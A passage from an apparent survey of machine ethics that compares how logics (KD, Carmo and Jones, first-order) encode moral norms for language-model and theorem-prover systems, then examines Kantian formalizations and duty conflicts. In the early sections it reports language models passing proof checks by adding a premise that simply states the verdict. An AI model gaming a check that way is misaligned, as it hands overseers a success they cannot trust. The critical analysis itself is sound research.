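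With Carmo and Jones's logic, the model wrote both reasons as conditional duties. After a failed proof, it added that when a refusal isn't autonomous, the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence. Let b be "the treatment would save the patient's life", r "the patient refuses", u "the refusal is not autonomous" and t "you give the treatment". The core of the argument is then:

1. O(t|b) (reason to treat)
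2. O(¬t|r) (reason not to treat)
3. O(t|u) (added during revision)
4. u (from the patient's confusion)
5. You have an actual duty to give the treatment (lines 3 and 4, factual detachment)

Farjami and colleagues count this as a success for the built-in approach because the logic can express reasons as conditional norms and derive an unconditional duty. But the proof uses neither of the original reasons. Line 3 goes directly from the refusal's defect to the verdict, so the model has more or less added the answer as a premise.

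Line 3 also doesn't cancel line 2. The patient refuses, so if you can still either treat or not treat, factual detachment gives you an actual duty not to treat as well. Carmo and Jones's rules combine duties only when you could fulfil them together, so these opposite duties don't produce a contradiction that the system's check could detect. The prover only has to derive the hypothesis, which it can do even if the opposite verdict also follows. Faithful-Refiner drops explanatory sentences that the proof doesn't use, so a system that kept this feature might delete line 2 and hide the conflict.

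### KD found proofs for about three quarters of the cases

A case counts as a success if the system finds a proof, with or without revisions. KD with GPT-4o did best, at 77.67%, or 80 of the 103 cases. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for GPT-4o and the second for DeepSeek:

| | First-order | KD | Preference-based | Carmo and Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 39.81 / 42.72 | 77.67 / 76.70 | 51.46 / 60.19 | 74.76 / 61.17 |
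| Average revisions, successful cases | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.60 / 0.43 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| Average solving time, successful cases (seconds) | 103.74 / 108.99 | 58.83 / 65.25 | 65.34 / 69.45 | 49.80 / 60.18 |
| Syntax error rate (%) | 2.9 / 3.9 | 1.9 / 7.8 | 12.6 / 16.5 | 5.8 / 19.4 |

KD needed the fewest revisions on average, and Carmo and Jones's logic had the shortest average solving time. These averages cover only successful cases, so each logic's average comes from a different set of cases.

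First-order logic generally led to fewer syntax errors than the deontic logics, although KD led to slightly fewer with GPT-4o. First-order logic had syntax errors in only three or four cases per model, while about 60 cases ended without a proof, so syntax errors don't explain its low success rate.

The difference between KD and first-order logic is much too large to be due to chance. But with GPT-4o, KD beat Carmo and Jones's logic by only three cases, which could easily be due to chance.

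The number of successes with GPT-4o also varies widely between types of case:

| Type of case | First-order | KD | Preference-based | Carmo and Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic (5) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Common sense (10) | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Default assumptions (17) | 12 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Links between modal terms (24) | 11 | 22 | 14 | 15 |
| Bioethics (47) | 6 | 36 | 18 | 39 |

First-order logic did best on common sense with both models, but ten cases are weak evidence. KD's overall lead over first-order logic is 39 cases, 30 of them from bioethics. If the five types of case counted equally, KD's success rate would be about 75% and first-order logic's about 58%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the mix of cases in the dataset.

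### KD also had simpler formulas

The first-order condition used an event-based notation that splits each sentence into many small claims. In this notation, which Quan and colleagues also used, "The nurse stopped the car" becomes:

∃e ∃n ∃c (Stopped(e) ∧ Nurse(n) ∧ Agent(e, n) ∧ Car(c) ∧ Patient(e, c))

Here e is the event of stopping, its agent is the nurse, and its "patient" is the car, the thing she acts on. The KD prompt has the model translate "You must stop the car" as Op, where p stands for "you stop the car", and reuse p whenever the same action comes up. The prover then only has to match letters, whereas with the event notation it has to establish that the agents, actions and objects in different formulas match.

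Simple formulas make proofs easier but contain less information. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) gives the example of a student who passes an exam. One translation uses a single predicate, PassedSomeExam(x), while another states that there is an exam for which the student has a sufficient grade. Only the second lets a prover infer that the student has a grade.

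The notation probably explains much of KD's lead in bioethics. KD's built-in principles connect obligations with one another and with permissions, but these cases mostly require a connection between reasons and obligations. With KD, as with first-order logic, the model had to write that connection itself. It may be easier to write a usable connection between two letters than between two descriptions of events.

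*Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) gives some independent evidence that notation matters. It compares four formal languages in systems that combine a language model with a solver, and finds that performance varies with the language, especially for small models. The proposed explanation is that some of these languages appear more often than others in the models' training data.

KD may also have made some proofs too easy. Its prompt includes a notation for asserting a formula at every world, but none for asserting it at just one. If the model used that notation for the facts of a case, those facts would all become obligatory, and a duty O(A → B) together with the fact A would wrongly yield OB.

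### A fairer comparison

The Isabelle file for KD includes seriality (every world has an acceptable world) as an axiom, so the prover can always derive permission from obligation. Farjami and colleagues describe no comparable set of axioms for the first-order condition, where the language model had to supply any links between moral words that a proof needed. Their experiment therefore compares a logic that comes with these links to one that doesn't, and can't show whether a designer should provide them as axioms or through operators.

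A fair control would give first-order logic the principles that KD contains, most simply by using the first-order translation of KD with seriality as its one axiom. The two versions validate the same arguments, so any remaining difference in success would come from how well the model writes the formulas and how easily the prover handles them.

The experiment should also vary the notation separately, for example by testing first-order logic with one simple predicate per action and KD with event-based descriptions. If first-order logic did as well as KD once it had the same axioms and equally simple formulas, the argument for built-in encoding would be convenience. If KD still did better, its operators would be helping the language model in some other way.

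### A proof of the wrong formulas

A valid proof is of little use if its formulas misstate the English. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) reports conflicting results on how well even leading models translate English into first-order logic, and finds problems with the datasets and procedures of two major tests.

Some mistranslations even help a proof. A false axiom such as "all animals are mammals" can provide the missing step in an argument whose conclusion is true. Faithful-Refiner therefore uses a language model to check words like "all" and "some" in the formulas against real-world facts. Quan and colleagues removed this check for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on three datasets. The share of explanations that ended up with a proof changed little, by between −7 and +4 percentage points. But errors with words like "all" rose by 4 to 10 points in a sample of formulas that people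 inspected, so the success rate alone does not show the check's benefit.

Newer models still make such errors. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash translate everyday arguments from e-SNLI, one of the datasets that BENR also draws on. With one method of repeated revision, Isabelle/HOL accepted 99.7% of the translations, but only 66.3% were both accepted and faithful to the English. The exact value of the 66.3% figure is uncertain, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also judged their faithfulness.

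Xu and colleagues also analyse how revision can turn a correct translation into an incorrect one. First, a check has to reject the correct version by mistake, which sends it back for revision. The system then keeps a worse version because no check covers the change, the relevant check misses the error, or progress with the prover takes priority over a warning about meaning.

Giving the prover priority is a particular concern in Farjami and colleagues' experiment, because success there means finding a proof. A faithful translation of a bad argument should fail. When it does, their system prompts the model for a better explanation, which may contain a new moral premise. This is useful for finding unstated assumptions, provided that a person then decides whether to accept them, but it also makes the success rate a poor measure of sound moral reasoning.

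A better test would include hypotheses that shouldn't follow, such as a duty to override a competent patient's refusal, and count how often each logic proves them. Without them, a more permissive logic has an advantage because only proofs count. KD's two kinds of detachment, for example, help it prove hypotheses but also led to the contradiction in Chisholm's puzzle.

### When a sentence contains "ought"

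To use O correctly, a language model also has to recognise which sentences state obligations. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found that words like "must" and "ought" strongly affect this judgment. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that express no obligation, such as "I play with the boy's cars", and asked language models whether each sentence was deontic, using 445 items per dataset.

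GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday sentences as deontic without these words and 98% with them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 0% to 54%. On average, the models classified 86% of everyday sentences with "must" as deontic, compared with 83% for "ought", 79% for "should" and 64% for "have to".

People respond to these words too, though less strongly. In a survey of 100 people, adding "must" to everyday sentences raised the average obligation rating from 1.90 to 3.33 on a five-point scale. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.10 to 4.90 on a scale from 0 to 5.

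Part of the effect may come from the wording of the question, since a sentence with "must" can reasonably be called deontic even if nobody has a real duty to play with toy cars. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o almost never said yes to the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. The words also had no consistent effect in 110 scenarios where something prevented a person from fulfilling an obligation. Giving the models four worked examples and asking them to reason reduced the average share of positive answers for everyday sentences with the added words from 88% to 28%.

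Park and colleagues didn't ask the models to write formulas, but a similar bias could affect models that do. Farjami and colleagues' method for KD looks for words like "must", "may" and "ought". In the case of the confused patient, the principle about autonomy contains "should", while the one about wellbeing only calls something "good". The model used O for the command to respect autonomy. Researchers could test for bias by rewording the principles in each BENR case, without changing their meaning, and checking whether the same proofs still work.

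Other evidence supports leaving the inferences to a prover. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models on short deontic arguments. Most did poorly on the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", although they tended to accept the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". GPT-4o's accuracy was 94% when the sentences agreed with common sense but 72% when they contradicted it. With either encoding, a prover's verdict on a formula doesn't depend on whether its content is plausible.

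At least one of GPT-4o's supposed errors is debatable. Given the premise that you must look after your health, it did not infer that you "can choose to" do so, because that phrase suggests an option. The benchmark counts this as a failure to recognise permission, but many people would reject the inference too. Someone translating "can choose to" into KD would have to decide whether P captures its meaning, which the prover cannot determine.

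### Results from newer models

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Farjami and colleagues cite a 2024 report for their DeepSeek model. They acknowledge that their results may not hold for other models or less tidy arguments.

Two recent papers study related tasks, but neither repeats the comparison between KD and first-order logic, so they don't settle the question. *DeonticBench* (2026) tests eleven models on applying statutes and policies to cases, with an option to translate the rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. All of them did poorly on the hardest problems, and more reasoning effort didn't consistently help. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses language models to translate legal provisions into a logic with built-in obligations and permissions,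 and compares different models and prompts.

Better models could narrow the gap by writing event-based formulas more reliably. They could also raise every logic's success rate by more often adding whatever premise completes the proof. A new experiment should therefore publish the added premises and have people judge whether each one is true and whether it merely restates the verdict.

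## Can one general moral principle replace a list of rules?

When a proof fails for lack of a moral premise, a designer can easily add one that states the verdict. Allowing only one moral premise, general enough to apply to every act, could rule this out. The best-known candidate is the Formula of Universal Law from Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that you should act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "I will make a false promise to get money". The formula doesn't refer to any particular kind of act, so a program that applied it wouldn't need a list of forbidden acts.

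To apply the test, you imagine a world where everyone acts on your maxim. Suppose everyone who needed money borrowed it and promised to repay it without meaning to. Philosophers disagree about what exactly goes wrong in that world, and Olson distinguishes three readings:

- *Logical*: the act becomes impossible. The practice of promising would collapse, so nobody could make a promise, true or false.
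- *Teleological*: the universal practice conflicts with a purpose that every rational agent has by nature, such as happiness.
- *Practical*: the act no longer achieves its purpose. Nobody would believe the promise, so it wouldn't get you any money.

The logical reading has trouble ruling out violence, because people can still kill in a world where everyone kills. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends the practical reading partly for this reason. In one example from this debate, a mother kills her crying children so that she can sleep. She has to be alive to sleep, but if every mother acted this way, her own mother might have killed her in infancy. This argument is less convincing than the one about promises, because the mother did survive infancy and killing her children would still let her sleep.

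### The principle as an axiom

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, adds the practical reading to the Isabelle version of Carmo and Jones's logic. It takes about 100 lines of code, and the principle itself is a single axiom. Her encoding is therefore axiomatic, although the logic underneath has its own built-in inferences about duties. She defines the terms as follows:

- A *maxim* is a triple (C, A, G), which means "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G".
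- Person s *wills* the maxim if s does A in every world where C is true: C → A(s) at every world.
- The maxim is *effective* for s if, at every world, G is true exactly when s wills the maxim.
- The maxim is *not universalizable* for s if it would be ineffective for s when everyone willed it.
- The maxim is *well-formed* if its circumstances contain neither the act nor the goal: ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)) at every world.

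The axiom is that if a well-formed maxim is not universalizable for someone, it is prohibited for that person. Singh restricts the axiom to well-formed maxims because she found that including maxims like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast" leads to a contradiction. So although the axiom is very general, it does not hold under every substitution, whereas KD's axiom D does.

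Her main example is lying. She describes a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly saying something false and whose goal requires someone to believe it. She also assumes that if everyone lies about a particular statement, nobody believes that statement. The intended argument then runs:

1. Everyone wills the maxim (supposition)
2. Everyone says the false thing (line 1, since the circumstances hold)
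3. Nobody believes it (line 2, assumption about trust)
4. The goal is not achieved (line 3, since the goal requires belief)
5. The maxim is not effective (lines 1 and 4)
6. The maxim is prohibited (line 5 and the axiom)

The proof that Isabelle accepted doesn't cite the assumption about trust, which suggests that her formal definition of "well-formed" is stronger than she intended.

The assumption about trust is a factual claim about how people respond to lies. If it is true, the axiom is the only moral premise in the argument. The framework can also distinguish lies from jokes. Someone joking may say the same false thing, but the goal is to amuse people, and nobody has to believe it for that to work. The argument therefore stops at line 3, and Singh's system classifies the joke as permissible. A list with the rule "do not say false things" would need an exception for jokes.

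Singh also tests her system on a famous objection to Kant. A murderer comes to your door and asks whether his intended victim is at home, and a ban on lying seems to require you to tell him. Korsgaard replies that the murderer is hiding his plans and assumes you don't know about them. Your maxim is then to lie to a liar, and it would still work if everyone adopted it, because he wouldn't expect you to be lying. Singh's system finds the lie permissible, but she notes in a code comment that the proof doesn't use Korsgaard's assumptions about what the murderer believes, so the result doesn't support Korsgaard's explanation.

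Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation of Kant's principle in 1976. In the version Singh encoded for comparison, whatever is permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. This rule stops people from making exceptions for themselves, but it doesn't imply that lying is wrong, because a world where everyone may lie satisfies it. Kroy's version passed two of Singh's eight tests, while hers passed all of them.

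### The principle as a rule of inference

Olson builds the test into the logic itself. His Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL) has operators for willing, causing and acting for a purpose. For(A, B) means that someone does A in order to achieve B, and this is the form of every maxim. Olson numbers his rules R1 to R6, which have nothing to do with the hospital robots. If Wills(A) means that the agent wills that A, the rules are:

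- R1: from Causes(A, B), infer A → B.
- R2: from Wills(A), infer ¬Wills(¬A).
- R3: from A → B, infer Wills(A) → Wills(B).
- R4: willing anything has certain preconditions, such as being alive.
- R5: from For(A, B), infer A and Wills(B).
- R6: from For(A, B), infer Causes(A, B).

FULL turns a maxim M into its universal law U by replacing names with variables. The agent and anyone or anything named in the purpose become "everyone" or "everything", and other names in the act become "someone" or "something". In Olson's example, Karli considers making Jan a false promise to repay a loan so that she has money to travel. U is "everyone who wills to have travel money makes someone a false promise".

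M is impermissible if a contradiction follows from the background facts together with Wills(U) and Wills(M), and permissible otherwise. An act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible.

Olson needs three background facts to show that Karli's maxim fails:

- B1: someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2: a promise to repay gets someone travel money only if the person who receives the promise believes it.
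- B3: people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Let d be "Karli makes Jan a false promise" and m be "Karli has travel money", so that M is For(d, m). The proof is:

1. Wills(U) (supposition)
2. Wills(someone makes a false promise) (line 1, B1 and R3)
3. Wills(nobody believes promises) (line 2, B3 and R3)
4. Wills(¬Causes(d, m)) (line 3, B2 and R3)
5. ¬Wills(Causes(d, m)) (line 4 and R2)
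6. Wills(M) (supposition)
7. Wills(Causes(d, m)) (line 6, R6 and R3)

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. Karli wills a world where false promises don't work, but by acting on her maxim she also wills that her own false promise works.

The proof doesn't need the universal law, though it looks like a faithful version of Kant's argument. If Karli acts on her maxim, she makes a false promise. By B3, one false promise is enough to stop anyone believing promises, so by B2 hers gets her no money. Wills(M) therefore leads to line 4 without assuming anything about what other people do. B3 is also false, because people have made many false promises and lenders still lend. Singh's assumption about trust is more plausible, because it applies only when everyone lies about the same thing. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and he plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most".

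The universal law does matter in his second example, where Karli considers murdering a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. Someone else wants the job too, so if everyone followed her maxim, that person would murder her and she wouldn't keep the job. But the argument depends on her wanting security. If she killed out of hatred and wanted only her victim's death, she could still achieve that in a world where everyone did the same.

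In the third example, Karli wants more leisure, so she never helps anyone. Everyone needs help at some point to stay alive, so in a world where nobody helped, she would be dead and unable to will anything. Olson concludes that Karli has a duty to help someone at some time. But FULL's definition of obligation keeps the purpose of the original maxim, so her duty is to help someone *in order to have leisure*. That is an odd result for a logic that Olson designed to assess people's reasons as well as their acts.

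### Why FULL forbids almost everything

Rule R3 has a more serious problem. Olson applies it to conditionals that depend on B1, B2 and B3, which are facts about the world, not truths of logic. If R3 applies to conditionals that depend on any known fact, anyone who wills anything also wills every known fact.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient a painkiller to relieve her pain. Let g be "the nurse gives the painkiller", p be "the patient is free of pain" and N be the maxim For(g, p). The patient is still in pain, so ¬p is a background fact:

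1. Wills(N) (supposition from the test)
2. N → g (R5)
3. N → (g → p) (R6 and R1)
4. N → p (lines 2 and 3)
5. Wills(p) (lines 1 and 4, R3)
6. ¬p
7. N → ¬p (line 6, since a conditional with a true "then" part is true)
8. Wills(¬p) (lines 1 and 7, R3)
9. ¬Wills(¬p) (line 5 and R2)

Lines 8 and 9 contradict each other, so the nurse's maxim is impermissible. The derivation doesn't use the universal law or anything specific to painkillers. It works for any maxim whose purpose hasn't yet been achieved, provided the background facts include this. People usually act because they haven't yet achieved their purpose, so FULL forbids nearly everything they do, including the operation by Olson's surgeon.

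By the same steps, the maxim of withholding the painkiller in order to relieve the pain is also impermissible. Giving the painkiller is then obligatory by FULL's definition of obligation, so it is both obligatory and impermissible for the same purpose.

A defender of FULL could block this derivation by adding times to purposes, since purposes concern the future. If p meant "the patient is free of pain at one o'clock", her pain at noon wouldn't make p false. But a similar derivation about the universal law would still work. Suppose we know of one nurse who wants to relieve a patient's pain and doesn't give a painkiller. Then U is false, so U → ¬U is true. R3 then lets us derive Wills(¬U) from Wills(U), which R2 rules out. A maxim would therefore fail whenever we knew of anyone who didn't follow it, even though the point of the test is to imagine a world that differs from ours.

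### Which facts belong in the imagined world?

The obvious repair is to apply R3 only when A → B is a theorem, just as KD already restricts necessitation to theorems. The implication from what the nurse wills to the patient's pain is not a theorem, so she no longer counts as willing the pain, and her maxim passes.

Unfortunately, Karli's maxim then passes too. B1, B2 and B3 aren't theorems either, so lines 2 to 4 of Olson's proof no longer follow. Logic alone doesn't rule out a world where everyone who wants travel money makes false promises and the promises still work.

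The designer could add that Karli wills B1, B2 and B3 as well as U. But R3 starts from a single willing, and FULL has no rule that joins several into one. With a new rule that takes us from Wills(A) and Wills(B) to Wills(A ∧ B), Olson's proof works again. The results depend on which facts R3 can use:

| Facts available inside "wills" | Karli's false promise | The nurse's painkiller |
|---|---|---|
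| All known facts | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| None | Permitted | Permitted |
| Facts the designer selects, with the new rule | Forbidden | Permitted |

Only the last row is acceptable, and it requires someone to decide what stays the same in the imagined world. Some of these decisions are easy. How lenders react to fraud should stay the same, while the fact that a particular nurse withheld a painkiller should not. Others are harder to settle and affect the verdict. If the imagined world keeps courts that reliably make borrowers repay, lenders may go on lending despite all the false promises, and Karli's maxim may pass. The designer no longer writes a list of norms but has to choose which facts stay the same for each kind of case, and a designer who already knows the desired verdict can choose facts that produce it.

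Philosophers noticed a version of this problem long before anyone tried to program the test. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, traces it to Hegel, who called Kant's formula an empty formalism. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, warns that a consistency test on maxims may forbid only the obviously contradictory ones. He considers adding "buttressing" rules to give the test more content.

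Kant seems to have done something similar in his argument against suicide, which relied on the further claim that self-love exists to further life. McDonald reports Powers's point that such principles generally hold but have exceptions, such as someone who dies to save people they love. A program would need a form of reasoning that lets it withdraw a conclusion when it finds an exception. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) therefore considers three ways to understand the test: as plain deduction from facts, as common-sense reasoning with exceptions, and as something like revising a set of beliefs to keep it coherent. He doesn't work out a formal system for any of them.

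### Permission requires the absence of a proof

Even with a satisfactory version of R3, a program could not always apply FULL's test, because FULL contains first-order logic, and no program can settle every question in first-order logic. If a maxim leads to a contradiction, a prover that searches systematically will eventually find it and so confirm that the maxim is forbidden, provided that finding it doesn't depend on another maxim being permitted. If there is no contradiction, the search may never end, so the program can't always confirm that a maxim is permitted.

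This is awkward for a robot like those Bringsjord and colleagues describe, which acts only when it can prove that it has permission. It might wait forever for permission to do something harmless. If it instead treated failure to find a contradiction as permission, it could do something terrible because the search ran out of time before finding one. Olson adds a default that a maxim is impermissible if it can't be proved permissible, but a program that runs out of time hasn't shown that no proof exists.

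Olson defines FULL only through rules of proof and leaves a semantics for later work, so there are no models yet for a model finder to search for. The designer could instead limit the test to a fixed, finite set of people and acts and replace "everyone" with a list of names. With suitable limits on the operators as well, a program could settle every case.

### Letting facts decide what is possible

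Hooker and Kim had already formulated a similar test without giving rules for what an agent wills. They evaluate an *action plan*, C(a) ⇒ A(a), which means that agent a regards conditions C as sufficient reason to do A. The plan passes only if:

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "a can rationally believe that". So the agent a must be able to rationally believe that if everyone had the same plan, its reasons could still apply and it could still act on them.

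In one example, someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone who wanted a watch did this, the shop would lock up the watches and install a security system. He could no longer get away with it, so his second reason would no longer apply and the plan fails.

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) strengthens "only if" to "if and only if". It calls the formula for a particular plan its *test proposition* and uses evidence to determine whether that proposition is true. For the theft, a researcher could ask shop owners how they would respond if stealing became widespread. This separates ethics from observation and avoids FULL's problem with R3, since no rule carries every known fact into the imagined world. But Kim and colleagues deliberately define no deductive system or semantics. A program can write out the test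 proposition, but a person or another system has to judge whether it is true.

They also don't rely on one principle. Besides passing the generalization test, a plan must respect other people's autonomy and produce at least as much utility as any alternative that passes the other two tests. McDonald argues that even the three together permit too much. Suppose all drivers agree that self-driving cars may swerve into a smaller group of pedestrians to save the people inside. Everyone could adopt this policy, everyone has consented to it and it saves the most lives, but he thinks it still wrongly uses the pedestrians as a mere means. He also points out that a world where nobody helps people in need is possible, so the generalization test doesn't rule out a plan to ignore them. Kant objected that nobody could rationally *will* such a world, which is closer to Olson's argument about Karli's leisure.

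### People as ends

McDonald recommends paying more attention to a second version of Kant's principle, under which you must always treat people as ends, never merely as means. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) turns this version into a program. The designer lists the available actions, their consequences, what causes what, the goal of each action, and who each event helps or harms.

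A person is treated as an end if some goal of the action benefits them and no goal harms them. Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of being treated as a means:

- *Narrow*: the person is affected by something that the action causes and that helps bring about the goal.
- *Broad*: the person is affected by any direct consequence of the action.

An action is permitted if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. Whether an action passes this test can depend on how treating someone as a means is defined. Suppose a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and Bob can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The narrow definition permits diverting the tram because the one person's death doesn't help save the five. The broad definition forbids it because that person counts as being treated as a means but not as an end.

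Unlike a utilitarian calculation, the principle can also forbid an act that benefits everyone it affects. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. Alice's happiness is a means to his goal but not part of it, so his act is impermissible. If his goal also includes Alice's happiness, the act is permissible.

The model is finite and every statement in it is either true or false, so a program can always decide whether an action is permitted. But the principle doesn't require Bob to rescue Alice from drowning, since he doesn't use her by walking past. Lindner and Bentzen add a second principle for this case: among the permitted actions, choose one whose goals benefit the most people. Lindner and Bentzen also can't explain Kant's claim that it is wrong to waste your talents, because both laziness and hard work benefit Bob.

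Much of the moral judgment is made in listing who is affected and how. Olson objects that this notion of being affected is informal and subjective. The goals are also a problem, at least for a machine. We can ask Bob whether he cares about Alice, but a robot's goals in this model are whatever the designer lists. Adding "Alice is happy" to those goals changes the verdict on the flowers even if the robot behaves as before.

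The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from what it takes to be an agent. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, and so must claim a right to them. Because the only basis for this claim is being an agent, consistency requires granting the same right to every other agent. Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller published a formalisation of his proof in Isabelle/HOL, which Singh cites as earlier work on ethics with LogiKEy. Checking the proof by machine can't settle whether needing something gives you grounds to claim a right to it, the step many critics reject.

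### "When my name is John Doe"

Any test of maxims has to deal with the objection that people can word a maxim so that it passes. Suppose John Doe adopts the maxim "I will lie for easy money if my name is John Doe." Few people share his name, so even if all of them lied for money, others would still trust what people say. The maxim seems to pass, although the lie is as wrong as any other.

Singh calls this a limitation of her system. Her code can't express the maxim properly, because it treats circumstances as true or false of a whole world rather than of a person. If "my name is John Doe" is true at a world, universalizing the maxim makes everyone there lie.

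One reply is that a person's name isn't morally relevant and so doesn't belong in the maxim. But someone then has to decide which circumstances are relevant, and the test provides no way to do that. Defenders of Kant also reword maxims. Critics have argued that a man who marries a man fails the test, because people would stop having children if all men did. Singh reports that the usual answer is that his maxim is really to marry the person he loves. That is surely a better description, but we recognise this because we know why people marry.

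Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to avoid this kind of tailoring, but people can tailor the purpose instead, because FULL replaces names with variables and leaves descriptions unchanged. If Karli's purpose were to have money for a trip to a cousin's third wedding, B1 would require someone else to have that unusual purpose. Olson defends B1 by arguing that Karli can never be certain that nobody shares her purpose, but her uncertainty doesn't make B1 true, and with a more realistic version of B3 the maxim could pass. People can also redescribe the act, as in Olson's example of a murderer who describes the killing as destroying a collection of cells.

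Hooker and Kim's better reply is that an action plan has to state the agent's actual reasons in their most general form. They imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren because traffic is making him late for a meeting with his boss. A plan limited to meetings with the boss in heavy traffic might pass, since those conditions rarely occur together. But suppose he would also use the siren if engine trouble made him late to collect his children. Then the boss and the traffic aren't essential to his reasoning. His real plan is to use the siren whenever it is important to be on time, he would otherwise be late and he can get away with it. If every ambulance driver did this, the city would crack down, so the plan fails. Similarly, John Doe's name doesn't belong in his maxim if he would still lie under another name.

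Hooker and Kim conclude that the test requires human judgment only about matters of fact, such as what the driver would do in other situations. For a machine, that fact is easy to check but less helpful. If a program may lie only when its user is called John Doe, it won't lie for any other user, so the narrow plan correctly describes its behaviour. Hooker and Kim would apply the test to the programmer, whom they regard as the agent. If she added the name only to get the rule past the test, it isn't part of her reason for letting the program lie, but a theorem prover can't determine her motives from the code.

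## How does each encoding handle exceptions and conflicts in new cases?

Designers cannot foresee every case, so their norms have to handle new ones. Some fit the existing terms, such as another patient in pain. Others need an exception, such as surgery under a rule never to harm anyone. In still others, two norms that are each sensible on their own require incompatible acts.

First-order axioms cover new cases that fit their existing terms. The norm against postponing pain relief contains "for all", so it covers a new patient, H3, as soon as someone adds the fact that H3 is in pain. In KD without quantifiers, each letter stands for a whole sentence, so a duty to relieve H2's pain implies nothing about H3. KD's general laws still apply (if relieving H3's pain is obligatory, it is permitted), but the designer has to add a duty to relieve H3's pain or use a version of KD with "for all". A model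 that computes duties from values covers H3 if its formula for value applies to H3.

### The surgeon and the willing patient

Olson's surgeon, who cuts into a willing patient, needs an exception, because a ban on harmful acts forbids the operation once the designer adds the fact that cutting harms Jan, the patient. Adding the fact that Jan consents doesn't help, because a first-order proof is still a proof after someone adds premises. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. The designer has to rewrite the axiom instead:

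∀a ∀p (Harms(a, p) ∧ ¬Consents(p, a) → Forbidden(a))

The prover can no longer derive that the operation is forbidden. But it also can't derive that a stabbing is forbidden until it can prove that the victim didn't consent, so without information about consent it reaches no verdict. Each further exception, such as one for unconscious accident victims, is one more thing the prover must rule out before it can derive a prohibition.

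KD is monotonic too, so building in O doesn't solve this. The conditional duties of system E do allow exceptions. Let h be "cutting would harm the patient", k "she consents" and c "the surgeon cuts". A ranking of worlds can make O(¬c|h) true while c is permitted given both h and k. But duties in E don't automatically carry over to more specific circumstances, even when the added detail is irrelevant. For example, O(¬c|h) implies nothing about what to do if cutting would harm the patient and it is raining. In the stronger logic G, duties carry over to any permitted circumstance, so the duty not to cut still holds when it is raining. But the same law applies to consent, so in G the surgeon's exception is consistent with the general duty only if the patient ought not to consent.

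Olson's solution is to assess the purpose along with the act. He argues that cutting a willing patient to save her life would still save her if everyone did the same, so the surgeon's maxim passes and nobody has to write an exception. The three approaches need different information:

| Norm | What someone has to tell the program | Verdict on the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Never harm | Cutting harms the patient | Forbidden |
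| Never harm without consent | Cutting harms the patient, and she consents | Not forbidden |
| Olson's test | The surgeon's purpose, what cutting causes, and what would happen if everyone followed her maxim | Permitted, according to Olson |

Olson asserts the last verdict without proving it in FULL, whose rules as printed forbid almost every act. Even a repaired version might reject the surgeon's maxim. FULL leaves circumstances out of maxims, so by Olson's definition the universal law is that everyone who wants to save someone's life cuts into that person. Jan's parents, who aren't surgeons, want to save her life, and if they cut her too, she would probably die. The designer could describe the act as "performs suitable surgery", but that description already contains much of the moral judgment. Consent affects the verdict only if the designer includes it in the description of the act. Otherwise,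 FULL would treat a competent patient who had refused the operation the same way as Jan.

### When two duties conflict

Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, give a simple example of a conflict. You have arranged to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you find your friend Max drowning in a canal. You can't both meet Emma and rescue Max, and you clearly ought to rescue Max. A program would have to reach that conclusion from general norms about promises and rescue.

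KD can't do this. Let e be "you meet Emma". The promise yields Oe, and the duty to rescue Max yields O¬e, because rescuing him rules out lunch. Axiom D makes these duties contradict each other, so every statement follows, including that you ought to leave Max to drown.

As in Chisholm's puzzle, dropping D isn't enough, because the combined duty would still make everything obligatory. A designer might therefore let duties combine only when they are consistent with each other. Nair and Horty show that this fails too. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink (m) and also ought not to, and let t be "you throw Sam into a canal":

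1. Om (premise)
2. O¬m (premise)
3. O(m ∨ t) (line 1, closure)
4. O((m ∨ t) ∧ ¬m) (lines 2 and 3, whose contents are consistent)
5. Ot (line 4, closure)

*Rightful Machines* (Wright 2018) discusses a logic that applies closure to a duty only if the act is also permitted. Because of line 2, meeting Sam isn't permitted, so line 3 no longer follows. Wright objects that such logics work around a conflict without resolving it. Suppose courts ought to punish killers and ought not to punish minors, and a minor has killed someone. The logic accepts both duties and only blocks further conclusions, such as that the court ought to imprison her, so the judge still doesn't know what to do.

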